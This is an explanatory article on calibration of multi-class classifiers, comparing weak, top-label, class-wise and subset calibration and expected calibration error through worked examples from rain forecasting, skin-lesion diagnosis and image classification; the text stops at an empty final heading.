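# Strong and weak calibration of multi-class classifiers, and calibration within groups defined by a sensitive attribute

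## What it means for a classifier's probabilities to be calibrated

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes and assigns a probability to each class. Its probabilities, like those of a human forecaster, are calibrated if they match how often the predicted events happen. For example, rain forecasts are calibrated if rain falls on about 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast, and likewise for every other forecast probability. This is close to a complete definition for two classes, such as rain and no rain, but with three or more classes there are several possible definitions, some stronger than others. A weak definition concerns only the probability of the class that the classifier picks, while a strong one concerns the whole list of probabilities. Either can also apply separately within groups of people, such as women and men.

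### The probability vector

A classifier that sorts photographs of skin lesions into benign, precancerous and malignant might report (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for one photograph. A list like this, with one non-negative number per class and a sum of 1, is called a probability vector. The classifier is a function $g$ that takes an input $x$ and returns a probability vector $g(x)$. The predicted class is the one with the largest entry, here benign, and that entry, 0.7, is the classifier's confidence.

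The ideal classifier would return the true probability of each class given everything in the photograph, but *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) points out that we can't expect to recover that function from a finite set of examples. Calibration is a more modest requirement, but it is enough for some important purposes, such as setting a threshold for action. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a false alarm that is four times as harmful as a missed case. The best rule is then to act only when the probability exceeds 4/(4+1) = 0.8. This rule works without adjustment only if 80 of every 100 cases given a probability of 0.8 are positive.

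### Two classes: the rain forecaster

The idea comes from meteorology. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from 1920 in which a forecaster named Hallenbeck grouped 123 rain forecasts into bands ten points wide and counted how often it rained in each. In the band from 40 to 49 percent there were 15 forecasts, and rain followed 8 of them, or 53 percent, so those forecasts ran a little low. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, gave the idea its standard wording: among the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster assigns 30 percent, the long-run proportion that occurs is 30 percent. For a two-class classifier that reports a probability $f(X)$ of the positive class, the condition is

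$$P(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = s) = s \quad \text{for every } s.$$

The bar in the formula means "among inputs for which". We gather all the inputs that received the score $s$ and count the positives among them. We therefore cannot judge a single forecast this way unless it was 0 or 1. For example, rain after a 30 percent forecast does not show that the forecast was wrong.

### What a third class changes

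With two classes, one probability determines the other. A 0.3 chance of rain means a 0.7 chance of no rain, so "all the days with the same forecast" has one natural reading. The phrase has several readings when there are three classes, because two probability vectors can agree in one entry and differ in the rest. Vaicenavicius and colleagues give the example of a driverless car whose classifier must choose between "no creature", "person" and "animal". The outputs (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1) have the same predicted class and confidence, but the car may need to behave quite differently if the remaining 0.1 is on "person" rather than "animal".

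To check calibration, one must first choose which part of the prediction to group inputs by. For weak calibration, inputs are grouped by confidence, so all those with confidence 0.9 go together. Strong calibration requires grouping only inputs whose entire probability vectors match. One can also group by the probability of a single class, for example by taking all inputs with a 0.1 probability of "person", whatever the other entries are.

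Vaicenavicius and colleagues and Silva Filho and colleagues both say that these definitions coincide when there are only two classes, but this holds only if one tracks the probability of a fixed class. Confidence discards the identity of the predicted class, so it can be calibrated even when the class probabilities are not. Suppose a spam filter assigns a spam probability of 0.8 to 100 emails, of which 90 are spam, and a spam probability of 0.2 to another 100, of which 30 are spam. Its confidence is 0.8 every time. It is right about 90 of the emails it marks as spam and 70 of those it lets through, so its accuracy is 160 out of 200, or 0.8, which matches its confidence. Yet both of its spam probabilities are off by 0.1. Pooling by confidence lets the two errors cancel, and with more classes there are many more ways for that to happen.

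### Putting a number on miscalibration

A computed probability such as 0.7134 may occur only once in a data set, which leaves nothing to count. The usual remedy is Hallenbeck's: divide the scale into bins, and compare the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency there. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

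$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,o_m - \bar{p}_m\,\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the total number of predictions, $n_m$ is the number in bin $m$, $\bar{p}_m$ is the average prediction in that bin, and $o_m$ is the observed frequency in that bin. An invented record of 100 rain forecasts illustrates the calculation for two-class calibration.

| Forecast range | Forecasts | Average forecast | Rainy days | Observed frequency | Gap | Weighted gap |
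|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 50 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.50 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 20 | 0.80 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.03 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.08, so the forecasts miss by eight percentage points on average.

The ECE depends on the bins. Merging the upper two gives a bin of 50 forecasts with an average of 0.62 and 32 rainy days, a frequency of 0.64. The gap shrinks to 0.02 and the ECE falls to 0.04, although the forecasts have not changed, because forecasts that were too low offset forecasts that were too high. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) gives an extreme case. A forecaster announces 30.01 percent on 200 days, of which 10 are rainy, and 29.99 percent on 100 days, of which 80 are rainy. Any bin that contains both forecasts has 90 rainy days in 300,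 or 30 percent, so the forecaster appears almost perfectly calibrated. When the two forecasts are treated separately, the average gap is about 33 percentage points. Very narrow bins do not solve this problem, since they hold too few cases to estimate the frequency reliably.

The ECE also depends on how predictions are binned. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) binned predictions by confidence and compared confidence with the share of correct predictions. Many later papers mean this version when they write "ECE". Binning the same predictions by the probability of malignancy, or by the whole probability vector, generally gives a different number, so an ECE is hard to interpret without knowing which notion of calibration it measures.

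### Calibration is not accuracy

Suppose that of 1,000 lesions seen at a clinic, 700 are benign, 200 precancerous and 100 malignant. These proportions are the base rates of the classes. A program that ignores the photographs and reports (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for every patient is perfectly calibrated, even in the strong sense, because all the lesions receive the same prediction and the classes occur among them in exactly those proportions. It is also nearly useless, since it does not distinguish between patients. Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, make the same observation about a model that reports the overall proportion of each tumour grade.

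Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that sorting the inputs into categories by any rule, then reporting the class frequencies within each category, gives a calibrated classifier. This works because every input that receives a vector $v$ comes from a category whose class frequencies are $v$, so the class frequencies among all those inputs are also $v$. Putting every input in one category gives a classifier that always reports the base rates, while sorting by every detail of the input gives the ideal classifier. Between these extremes there are typically infinitely many calibrated classifiers for the same problem, including ones that sort patients by something as irrelevant as the day of the week.

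Sorting the clinic's lesions by width would be more sensible. Suppose the 500 narrow lesions include 450 benign, 40 precancerous and 10 malignant, and the 500 wide ones include 250, 160 and 90. The classifier now reports (0.9, 0.08, 0.02) for narrow lesions and (0.5, 0.32, 0.18) for wide ones. It is still calibrated, and it still predicts "benign" for every lesion, so its accuracy stays at 70 percent. But it is more informative, because a doctor would treat an 18 percent chance of malignancy differently from a 2 percent chance.

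The improvement appears in the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the reported vector and the outcome (1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others), averaged over the inputs. Lower scores are better. Silva Filho and colleagues explain how the score splits into a calibration loss and a refinement loss. The refinement loss comes from reporting the same vector for inputs of different classes. Both clinic models have a calibration loss of zero, but the refinement loss is 0.46 for the base-rate model and about 0.40 for the model that uses width.

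A classifier can also be accurate but miscalibrated, as when it is right 95 percent of the time but always reports a confidence of 1. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the practical harm of such miscalibration with two British models of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, which were compared on 2 million patients. The models ranked patients almost equally well. The AUC, the chance that a model places a random patient who develops the disease above one who does not, was 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But NICE Framingham overestimated the risks. At the usual treatment threshold of 20 percent, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, almost twice the 110 selected by the well-calibrated QRISK2-2011.

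### Groups and base rates

A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, by which researchers group people when they examine a system's fairness. A class can have a different base rate in each group. Base rates also vary between other populations. In an example from Van Calster and colleagues, 31 percent of the patients used to develop a model of coronary artery disease had the disease, compared with 44 percent at the Austrian hospital that later tested it.

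Such differences are one reason a calibrated model can be miscalibrated within groups. Suppose half of the skin clinic's patients belong to a group in which 15 percent of lesions are malignant, and half to a group in which 5 percent are. The model that reports 10 percent for everyone is still calibrated for the clinic as a whole, but it underestimates the risk in the first group and overestimates it in the second.

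### "Weak" and "strong" in different fields

The same few notions of calibration go by what Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, call a "perplexing variety of names". Here, weak calibration means that among inputs with confidence $p$, the predicted class is right a fraction $p$ of the time. This is most often called confidence calibration, though Guo and colleagues called it "perfect calibration". Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, also lists it as "top-label calibration", a name better kept for the stricter version that must hold separately for each predicted class. Strong calibration means that among inputs with the same predicted probability vector, each class occurs with exactly the frequency the vector gives it. Widmann and colleagues chose the word "strong"; other authors call it canonical, multiclass,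 joint, full or auto-calibration.

Clinical statisticians use "weak" and "strong" calibration differently. Their usage goes back to *A calibration hierarchy for risk models* (Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, 2016), which ranks four levels of calibration for models of a yes-or-no outcome: mean, weak, moderate and strong. "Weak" there means that a logistic curve fitted to predictions and outcomes has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, so that on average the predicted risks are neither too high nor too low, and neither too extreme nor too close to the average. The rain forecaster's condition is only "moderate". "Strong" means that the predicted risk is right for every combination of patient characteristics, which Van Calster and colleagues regard as utopian. The clinic's base-rate model is strongly calibrated in the sense used here but would fail that test badly. The difference in terms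 matters particularly for work on fairness. For example, *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* reports weak calibration by race and gender, meaning the intercept and slope.

"Strong" and "weak" calibration have a third usage in the theory of sequential forecasting, where a forecaster must stay calibrated against an adversary who picks the outcomes. *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* (Hazan and Kakade, 2012) defines strong calibration by assigning each forecast to the nearest point of a fine grid and checking every point separately. Weak calibration spreads each forecast smoothly over the neighbouring points, so that errors in nearly identical forecasts, such as 30.01 and 29.99 percent, can offset each other. Fixed rules can achieve weak calibration but not strong calibration, because an adversary who can compute the forecast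 in advance will make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50 percent and keep it dry otherwise. Both versions apply to the whole probability vector, so neither is weak calibration in the classifier's sense. Foster and Hart proved this "weak" notion essentially equivalent to one they call smooth calibration, and recent work such as *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) uses that less confusing name.

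## Weak calibration: confidence in the predicted class

Weak calibration compares a classifier's confidence with how often its predicted class turns out to be right. If $\arg\max g(X)$ is the predicted class and $\max g(X)$ is the confidence, the condition is

$$P\bigl(Y = \arg\max g(X) \,\bigm|\, \max g(X) = p\bigr) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Suppose the skin-lesion classifier reports a confidence of 0.7 for 200 lesions, labeling 120 benign, 50 precancerous and 30 malignant. To check weak calibration at 0.7, we pool all 200 predictions, regardless of predicted class, and count the correct ones. If there are 140, the classifier is weakly calibrated at that confidence.

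Weak calibration reduces a problem with any number of classes to the yes-or-no question of whether the prediction is right, so the rain forecaster's methods apply unchanged. A reliability diagram groups the predictions into bins by confidence and plots the accuracy in each bin. If the classifier is weakly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. The ECE for weak calibration measures how far they are from it on average.

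### How it became the default

In 2005 Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana reported that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that this no longer held for the much larger networks then in use. In one comparison, they used CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes. The average confidence of LeNet, a five-layer network designed in 1998, was close to its accuracy, and its ECE for weak calibration was 4.85 percent. A 110-layer network of the newer ResNet type was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy, and its ECE was 16.53 percent.

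The figure was typically between 4 and 10 percent across the image and text datasets in the study. It was below 1 percent on two of them, photographs of house numbers and Reuters news articles, where the networks made very few mistakes.

Guo and colleagues then varied the design of the networks and found that calibration got worse with more layers, wider layers, batch normalization (a technique that stabilises training) and less weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They suggested a mechanism but did not claim to have shown causes. Training rewards a network for giving a high probability to the true class of each training example. Once the network classifies nearly all of those examples correctly, it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident, and a large network has more capacity to do so. On new images, accuracy does not rise to match the extra confidence. In one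 training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29 to 27 percent while the predicted probabilities got worse, as measured by the log of the probability given to the true class.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) later found that recent or highly accurate image models were not generally worse calibrated than older ones. The type of architecture seemed to matter more than size or the amount of pretraining, and vision transformers were among the best calibrated. Individual vision transformers can still be miscalibrated, however. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025), in *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, measured a weak calibration error of 9.45 percent for one on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

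Weak calibration became the default partly because the whole procedure is easy. It gives one number per model, and Guo and colleagues also offered a way to reduce the error they found. Their method, temperature scaling, adjusts all of a network's probabilities with a single parameter, which took a fraction of a second to fit and cut the ResNet's calibration error from 16.53 to 1.26 percent. Weak calibration also suited the uses they had in mind, such as a diagnostic system that passes a case to a doctor when its confidence is low. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) acknowledges the flaws of the ECE but calls it the standard metric for comparing methods. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, presents weak calibration as its first definition.

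### What the check ignores: the other classes

Widmann and colleagues point out that the 2017 finding covers only the most confident prediction for each input, so it does not show whether the other entries of the probability vector are calibrated. In the road-scene example of Vaicenavicius and colleagues, the two predictions for "no creature", "person" and "animal" are (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1). Both have a confidence of 0.9 in "no creature", so they are pooled together, which can hide errors in the probabilities of "person" and "animal".

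Suppose the car's classifier gives the first vector to 1,000 images and the second to another 1,000, and that 900 images in each set are empty. Suppose the other 100 in the first set all show animals, and the other 100 in the second all show people. The classifier has then swapped the probabilities of a person and an animal. In the second set, for example, it puts the probability of a person at zero, although one image in ten shows a person. Its weak calibration error is still zero, because 1,800 of its 2,000 predictions of "no creature" are correct, which matches its confidence of 0.9.

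Widmann and colleagues give the example of a model that grades tumours from 1 to 4. Whether it outputs the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) or (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3), the model predicts grade 1 with confidence 0.5. But the chance of a grade 3 or 4 tumour is 0.2 under the first and 0.4 under the second, a difference that could well change the choice of therapy. They conclude that users can only "partly trust" a weakly calibrated model.

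### What the check ignores: which class was predicted

Even the confidence can mislead, as *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) shows with an example of two equally common kinds of patient, set out here for 100 people.

| Patient | Predicted disease | Confidence | Number of patients | Correct predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.6 | 50 | 10 | 0.2 |
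| b | 2 | 0.6 | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |

Both predictions have confidence 0.6, so we pool them. The accuracy in the pool is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.6, so the weak calibration error is zero. But a confidence of 0.6 is wrong for both patients, since patient a has the predicted disease with probability 0.2 and patient b has it with probability 1.

Gupta and Ramdas argue that the problem comes from pooling predictions of different diseases. In practice, a confidence always comes with a predicted class. A patient who hears "disease 1, with probability 0.6" wants to know what fraction of the people who were told the same thing had disease 1. Weak calibration guarantees only that, among everyone given a confidence of 0.6 for any disease, 60 percent had the disease predicted for them.

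Their repair is top-label calibration, which makes the same comparison separately for each predicted class:

$$P\bigl(Y = c \,\bigm|\, \arg\max g(X) = c,\ \max g(X) = p\bigr) = p \quad \text{for every class } c \text{ and every } p.$$

The corresponding ECE averages the gaps over every combination of predicted class and confidence. For the two patients it is 0.5 × |0.2 − 0.6| + 0.5 × |1.0 − 0.6| = 0.4.

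The top-label error is never smaller than the weak error. To see why, take the 200 lesions with confidence 0.7, and suppose the 140 correct predictions divide among the classes as follows.

| Predicted class | Lesions | Correct | Accuracy | Accuracy minus confidence | Weighted by share of lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 120 | 96 | 0.80 | +0.10 | +0.060 |
| Precancerous | 50 | 32 | 0.64 | −0.06 | −0.015 |
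| Malignant | 30 | 12 | 0.40 | −0.30 | −0.045 |

The weak error is the absolute value of the sum of the last column, which is 0. The top-label error is the sum of the absolute values, which is 0.12. Gaps of opposite sign can cancel in the weak error but not in the top-label error, so the top-label error is never smaller. Gupta and Ramdas prove this in general with Jensen's inequality, which in this case means that the absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values. Every top-label calibrated classifier is therefore also weakly calibrated, but the converse does not hold. The two errors are equal when, at each level of confidence, no class is overconfident while another is underconfident.

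The cancellation in the table hides a harmful error. When the classifier calls a lesion malignant with confidence 0.7, the lesion is malignant only 40 percent of the time. Pooling hides this overconfidence because the classifier is underconfident when it predicts benign. Errors on rare classes are especially easy to hide this way because those classes carry little weight in the pool.

### A test on real images

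Gupta and Ramdas looked for the same effect in a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, using the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They sorted the predictions into ten bins by confidence. In the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, the mean confidence was about 0.545 and the overall accuracy was almost the same, so the network looked well calibrated. But within that bin, its accuracy was only about 0.2 when it predicted the first class and about 0.9 when it predicted the eighth.

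These two figures need some caution. Nearly 92 percent of the predictions fell in the top bin, from 0.9 to 1, which left only about 800 for all the others. That is an average of ten for each combination of eight bins and ten classes, so chance alone would typically move the observed accuracy by about 0.16. Also, in an appendix to the same paper, the largest gap in the bin these figures describe is roughly 0.15, which does not fit with an accuracy of 0.2 or 0.9.

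The top bin gives firmer evidence, although the effect there is smaller. The gap between confidence and accuracy in that bin was about 0.01 overall, but about 0.05 for predictions of the fourth class. Those predictions made up roughly 8 percent of the test set, or about 800 images, which is too many for chance to explain the larger gap.

Gupta and Ramdas also computed both errors for four network architectures on CIFAR-10, using every number of bins from 5 to 25. The top-label error was often two to three times the weak error. Some of that ratio is probably noise, because dividing the predictions among ten classes leaves fewer in each group, and chance gaps between confidence and accuracy that would cancel if the classes were pooled no longer do. The top-label errors were still small, between 0.023 and 0.029 with 15 bins. On CIFAR-100, they ranged from 0.103 to 0.127. Weak calibration therefore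 understated the problem for these networks, but it was not meaningless for them, whereas it is for the two patients.

### When weak calibration is enough

The main practical argument for weak calibration is that checking it takes relatively little labelled data. Every labelled example shows whether the predicted class was right, so all the examples can be used in a single check, however many classes there are. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* contrasts this with treating each class as its own yes-or-no problem. With 25,000 labelled ImageNet photographs, each of the 1,000 classes would have only about 25 positive examples.

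Hegazy and colleagues cite a proof that, for any choice of bins, some classifier has a binned error that differs from its true weak calibration error by at least 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1. They avoid bins by searching for the range of confidence where the gap between confidence and accuracy, multiplied by the share of predictions in that range, is largest. For example, a gap of 0.1 in a range containing a fifth of all predictions counts as 0.02. The amount of data needed to estimate this largest weighted gap does not grow with the number of classes.

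The binned error is also a poor basis for comparing forecasters. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows that a forecaster can lower the expected error by predicting a less likely class. Suppose there are ten classes, and the forecaster knows that the most likely has probability 0.5 and another has probability 0.15. The forecaster could name either class and report its true probability as the confidence. But in a finite sample the observed accuracy differs from the true probability by chance, and the variance of a single outcome is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the first class and only 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275 for the second. Naming the less likely class therefore gives a lower squared calibration error on average, although it makes the prediction worse. The paper corrects this by adding a small penalty for wrong predictions, at most 1/n for n examples, which is enough to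 make naming the most likely class the best choice.

A more principled defence starts from what users do with a prediction. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) considers a user who must either report the predicted class or answer "I don't know". A correct report has a loss of 0, a wrong one has a loss of 1, and "I don't know" has a fixed loss $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Reporting a class with confidence $p$ has an expected loss of $1 - p$, so the user should report it when $p$ is greater than $1 - \beta$. If $\beta = 0.2$, for instance, the user should report the class only when the confidence is above 0.8.

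Zhao and colleagues prove that a classifier is weakly calibrated exactly when users of this kind can correctly calculate their average loss in advance, for every value of $\beta$ and every confidence threshold. It follows that no other threshold would serve them better. This result covers many real uses, including the diagnostic system that hands uncertain cases to a doctor, provided all its mistakes are equally serious. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* adds detecting inputs unlike the training data and choosing which examples people should label next. It calls stronger notions of calibration "both difficult and useless" for such purposes.

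Weak calibration still has some use, as the two patients show. Let "I don't know" have a loss of 0.5. Both predictions have confidence 0.6, so the user reports both and expects an average loss of 0.4. This is correct, since the report is wrong for 80 percent of the first kind of patient and for none of the second. Answering "I don't know" every time would give a loss of 0.5, so reporting both is the best that a confidence threshold can do. But a user who knew how unreliable predictions of disease 1 were could decline only those, and reduce the average loss to 0.25. The guarantee of Zhao and colleagues only compares confidence thresholds with one another, and a rule that also uses the predicted class can do better than all of them. Top-label calibration would have given this user the necessary information, but it requires enough labelled examples for each predicted class.

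The defence also holds only if all mistakes are equally harmful. Zhao and colleagues describe decisions of this kind as a "tiny subset" of those that people care about. Mistaking a malignant lesion for a benign one does more harm than the opposite mistake, so a doctor needs to know the probability of malignancy even when the predicted class is "benign". Top-label calibration does not supply that probability. The two road-scene predictions have the same predicted class and confidence, so a classifier that confuses people with animals when assigning the remaining 0.1 of probability passes the top-label test too.

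## Calibration of each class taken one at a time

Class-wise calibration concerns the probability of each class, whether or not it is the predicted one. To check it, we take one class, gather all the inputs that received the same probability for it, and ignore the rest of their probability vectors. If the skin-lesion classifier puts malignancy at 0.1 for 300 lesions, then 30 of them should be malignant, however the classifier divides the other 0.9 between "benign" and "precancerous". The same must hold for every class and every probability. If $g_k(X)$ is the entry for class $k$, the condition is

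$$P\bigl(Y = k \,\bigm|\, g_k(X) = p\bigr) = p \quad \text{for every class } k \text{ and every } p.$$

Silva Filho and colleagues credit the idea to a 2002 paper by Zadrozny and Elkan. It turns a problem with $K$ classes into $K$ yes-or-no problems, such as "malignant or not", each of which has to meet the rain forecaster's condition. Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, proposed a matching error measure, the class-wise ECE. It is the rain forecaster's ECE, computed for each class and then averaged over the classes:

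$$\text{class-wise ECE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_{km}}{n}\,\bigl|\,o_{km} - \bar{p}_{km}\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_{km}$ is the number of inputs whose predicted probability for class $k$ falls in bin $m$. Among those inputs, $o_{km}$ is the observed frequency of class $k$ and $\bar{p}_{km}$ is its average predicted probability.

Class-wise ECE detects the error that weak calibration does not detect in the road-scene example, where the classifier swapped the probabilities of a person and an animal. The images given a 0.1 probability of "person" contain no people, while a tenth of the images given a probability of 0 contain a person. The predicted probability differs from the actual frequency by 0.1 in both groups, so the error for "person" is 0.1. The error is also 0.1 for "animal" and 0 for "no creature", and the average over the three classes is about 0.067.

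Kull and colleagues found a milder version of this in a real wide ResNet tested on CIFAR-10. After temperature scaling, a statistical test no longer rejected weak calibration at the 1 percent level. Yet the predicted probability of class 2 was below the observed frequency in every bin, and class 4 had the opposite error. (The paper calls the error for class 2 over-estimation, but its description of the plot implies under-estimation.) The same test firmly rejected class-wise calibration. Temperature scaling has only one parameter, so it cannot raise the probabilities of one class while lowering those of another.

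### Calibrated classes with a miscalibrated confidence

Class-wise calibration does not imply weak calibration, although it covers every entry of the vector and Lane calls it "more restrictive" because overestimates for one class cannot offset underestimates for another. Silva Filho and colleagues give a counterexample with 40 instances and three classes.

| Probability vector | Instances | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Predicted class | Correct |
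|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 10 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 10 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Every class is calibrated. For example, class 1 has a predicted probability of 0.4 in 20 instances and occurs in 3 + 5 = 8 of them. It has a predicted probability of 0.3 in the other 20 and occurs in 4 + 2 = 6 of them. The counts for classes 2 and 3 also match their predicted probabilities.

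The classifier's confidence is 0.4 for the 20 instances with the vectors (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). It classifies 4 + 3 = 7 of these correctly, so its accuracy on them is 0.35 rather than 0.4, and weak calibration fails.

The two checks group the instances differently. For class 1, the class-wise check pools instances with the prediction (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and instances with the prediction (0.4, 0.6, 0). Class 1 occurs less often than predicted in the first group and more often in the second, so the two errors offset each other. The weak check leaves out the second group because class 1 is not the predicted class, so the shortfall in the first group is not offset.

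This can happen only at confidences of 0.5 or less. A class with a probability above 0.5 is always the predicted class, because the others have less than 0.5 between them. The inputs with a probability of 0.7 for class 1 are therefore exactly those for which the classifier predicts class 1 with confidence 0.7. If class 1 is calibrated, 70% of these inputs belong to class 1, so the confidence is correct. The same reasoning applies to every class and every confidence above 0.5, so class-wise calibration guarantees both weak and top-label calibration in that range. In the example, the accuracy at confidence 0.6 is 12 out of 20, or 0.6.

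Silva Filho and colleagues call such failures rare, which is plausible for accurate networks, since most of their confidences are well above one half. A classifier that often spreads its probability over several classes is more vulnerable to them. Strictly speaking, neither notion implies the other, because the predictions for the 40 instances are class-wise but not weakly calibrated, and the reverse is true of the swapped road-scene classifier.

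### Calibrated classes need not add up

Many users care about a group of classes rather than a single one. Someone sorting photographs may want to know whether a picture shows an animal, and the natural estimate is the sum of the probabilities of the animal classes. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, point out that this sum can be far from calibrated even if every class is calibrated. Their example has the classes "cat" and "dog" but no figures. The table below gives an invented example with four classes and four equally common predictions.

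| Prediction for cat, dog, car, tree | True frequencies | "Cat or dog", predicted | "Cat or dog", true |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 0.8 | 1 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4) | (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.2 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two of the vectors give "cat" a probability of 0.4. Cats appear in 50 percent of the photographs with one of these vectors and 30 percent with the other, which averages to 40 percent. The other two vectors give "cat" a probability of 0.1, and the frequencies are 0 and 20 percent, which average to 10 percent. The other three classes follow the same pattern, so the classifier is class-wise calibrated. But the photograph always shows a cat or a dog when the classifier gives "cat or dog" a probability of 0.8, and never when it gives 0.2.

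The errors for single classes cancel because each check pools two different vectors. With (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" are both too low by 0.1. The "cat" error cancels against the vector (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1), and the "dog" error against (0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4). Grouping by the sum puts (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) in a group of its own, where the two errors add up to 0.2. Checking weak calibration does not reveal the problem either, because the confidence is always 0.4 and the prediction is right 40 percent of the time overall (50 percent for the first two vectors in the table and 30 percent for the last two).

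An example like this needs at least four classes. With three, the probability of any pair is 1 minus the probability of the third class, so the pair is calibrated if the third class is. In the road scene, for instance, the probability of "person or animal" is 1 minus the probability of "no creature". With four classes, the classes outside a pair form another pair, so calibration of each single class doesn't guarantee calibration of the pair.

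The number of such yes-or-no questions grows quickly with the number of classes. Excluding the trivial sets (no class and all classes), and counting a set and its complement as one question, $K$ classes allow $2^{K-1} - 1$ questions. Three classes allow 3 questions, and class-wise calibration covers them all. Four classes allow 7, of which 4 concern a single class and 3 concern pairs. Ten classes allow 511, of which only 10 concern a single class.

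The errors can also go in opposite directions. In the example, the probabilities of "cat or dog" are not extreme enough, but those of "cat or car" are too extreme. For "cat or car", a prediction of 0.8 comes true 60 percent of the time, and a prediction of 0.2 comes true 40 percent of the time. "Cat or tree" always gets 0.5, which is correct. A user therefore cannot fix the sums by making them all more extreme or all less extreme.

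Gopalan and colleagues use "subset calibration" to mean that the summed probability is calibrated for every set of classes. A user who knows in advance which grouping matters needs only a narrower check. Vaicenavicius and colleagues described a check in which the user divides the classes into fixed groups, adds up the probabilities in each group, and tests calibration as if the groups were the classes. They tried this on LeNet by combining the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into three groups. Gopalan and colleagues wanted a guarantee for groupings not chosen in advance. That is much harder to compute, so they turned to a relaxed version with its own algorithms.

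Strong calibration implies subset calibration, because if every entry of a vector matches the frequencies, so does every sum of entries. Subset calibration does not imply strong calibration. The 40-instance classifier has only three classes, so it is calibrated for every set of them, but its confidence of 0.4 is wrong.

### When the classes form a tree

Classes often come in a hierarchy. A diagnosis may first identify a group of diseases and then a disease within it, and an image classifier may first separate animals from objects. Futami, Huang and Takeuchi (2026) note in *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions* that calibrating the most specific classes does not in general ensure that the probabilities are calibrated where the hierarchy branches.

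The cat-and-dog example shows this if its first fork separates animals from objects and its second separates cats from dogs. The vector (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1) gives a probability of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 that an animal is a cat, but the true share is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The vector (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) correctly gives a probability of 0.5 that an animal is a cat, but its probability of an animal is 0.8 when it should be 1. Both vectors give "cat" a probability of 0.4, which is 0.1 too high for the first vector because of the error at the second fork, and 0.1 too low for the second vector because of the error at the first fork. These errors cancel, so "cat" looks calibrated.

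Futami and colleagues propose measuring the error at each fork before adding the errors, so that errors from different forks cannot cancel. They argue that if a model overestimates the benefit of a treatment, its developers need to know whether it misjudges the disease group or the severity within that group, because the two mistakes need different corrections. They weight each fork by its effect on the user's decision, so confusing cats with dogs does not matter when the user only wants to know whether there is an animal.

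### How an average can hide one bad class

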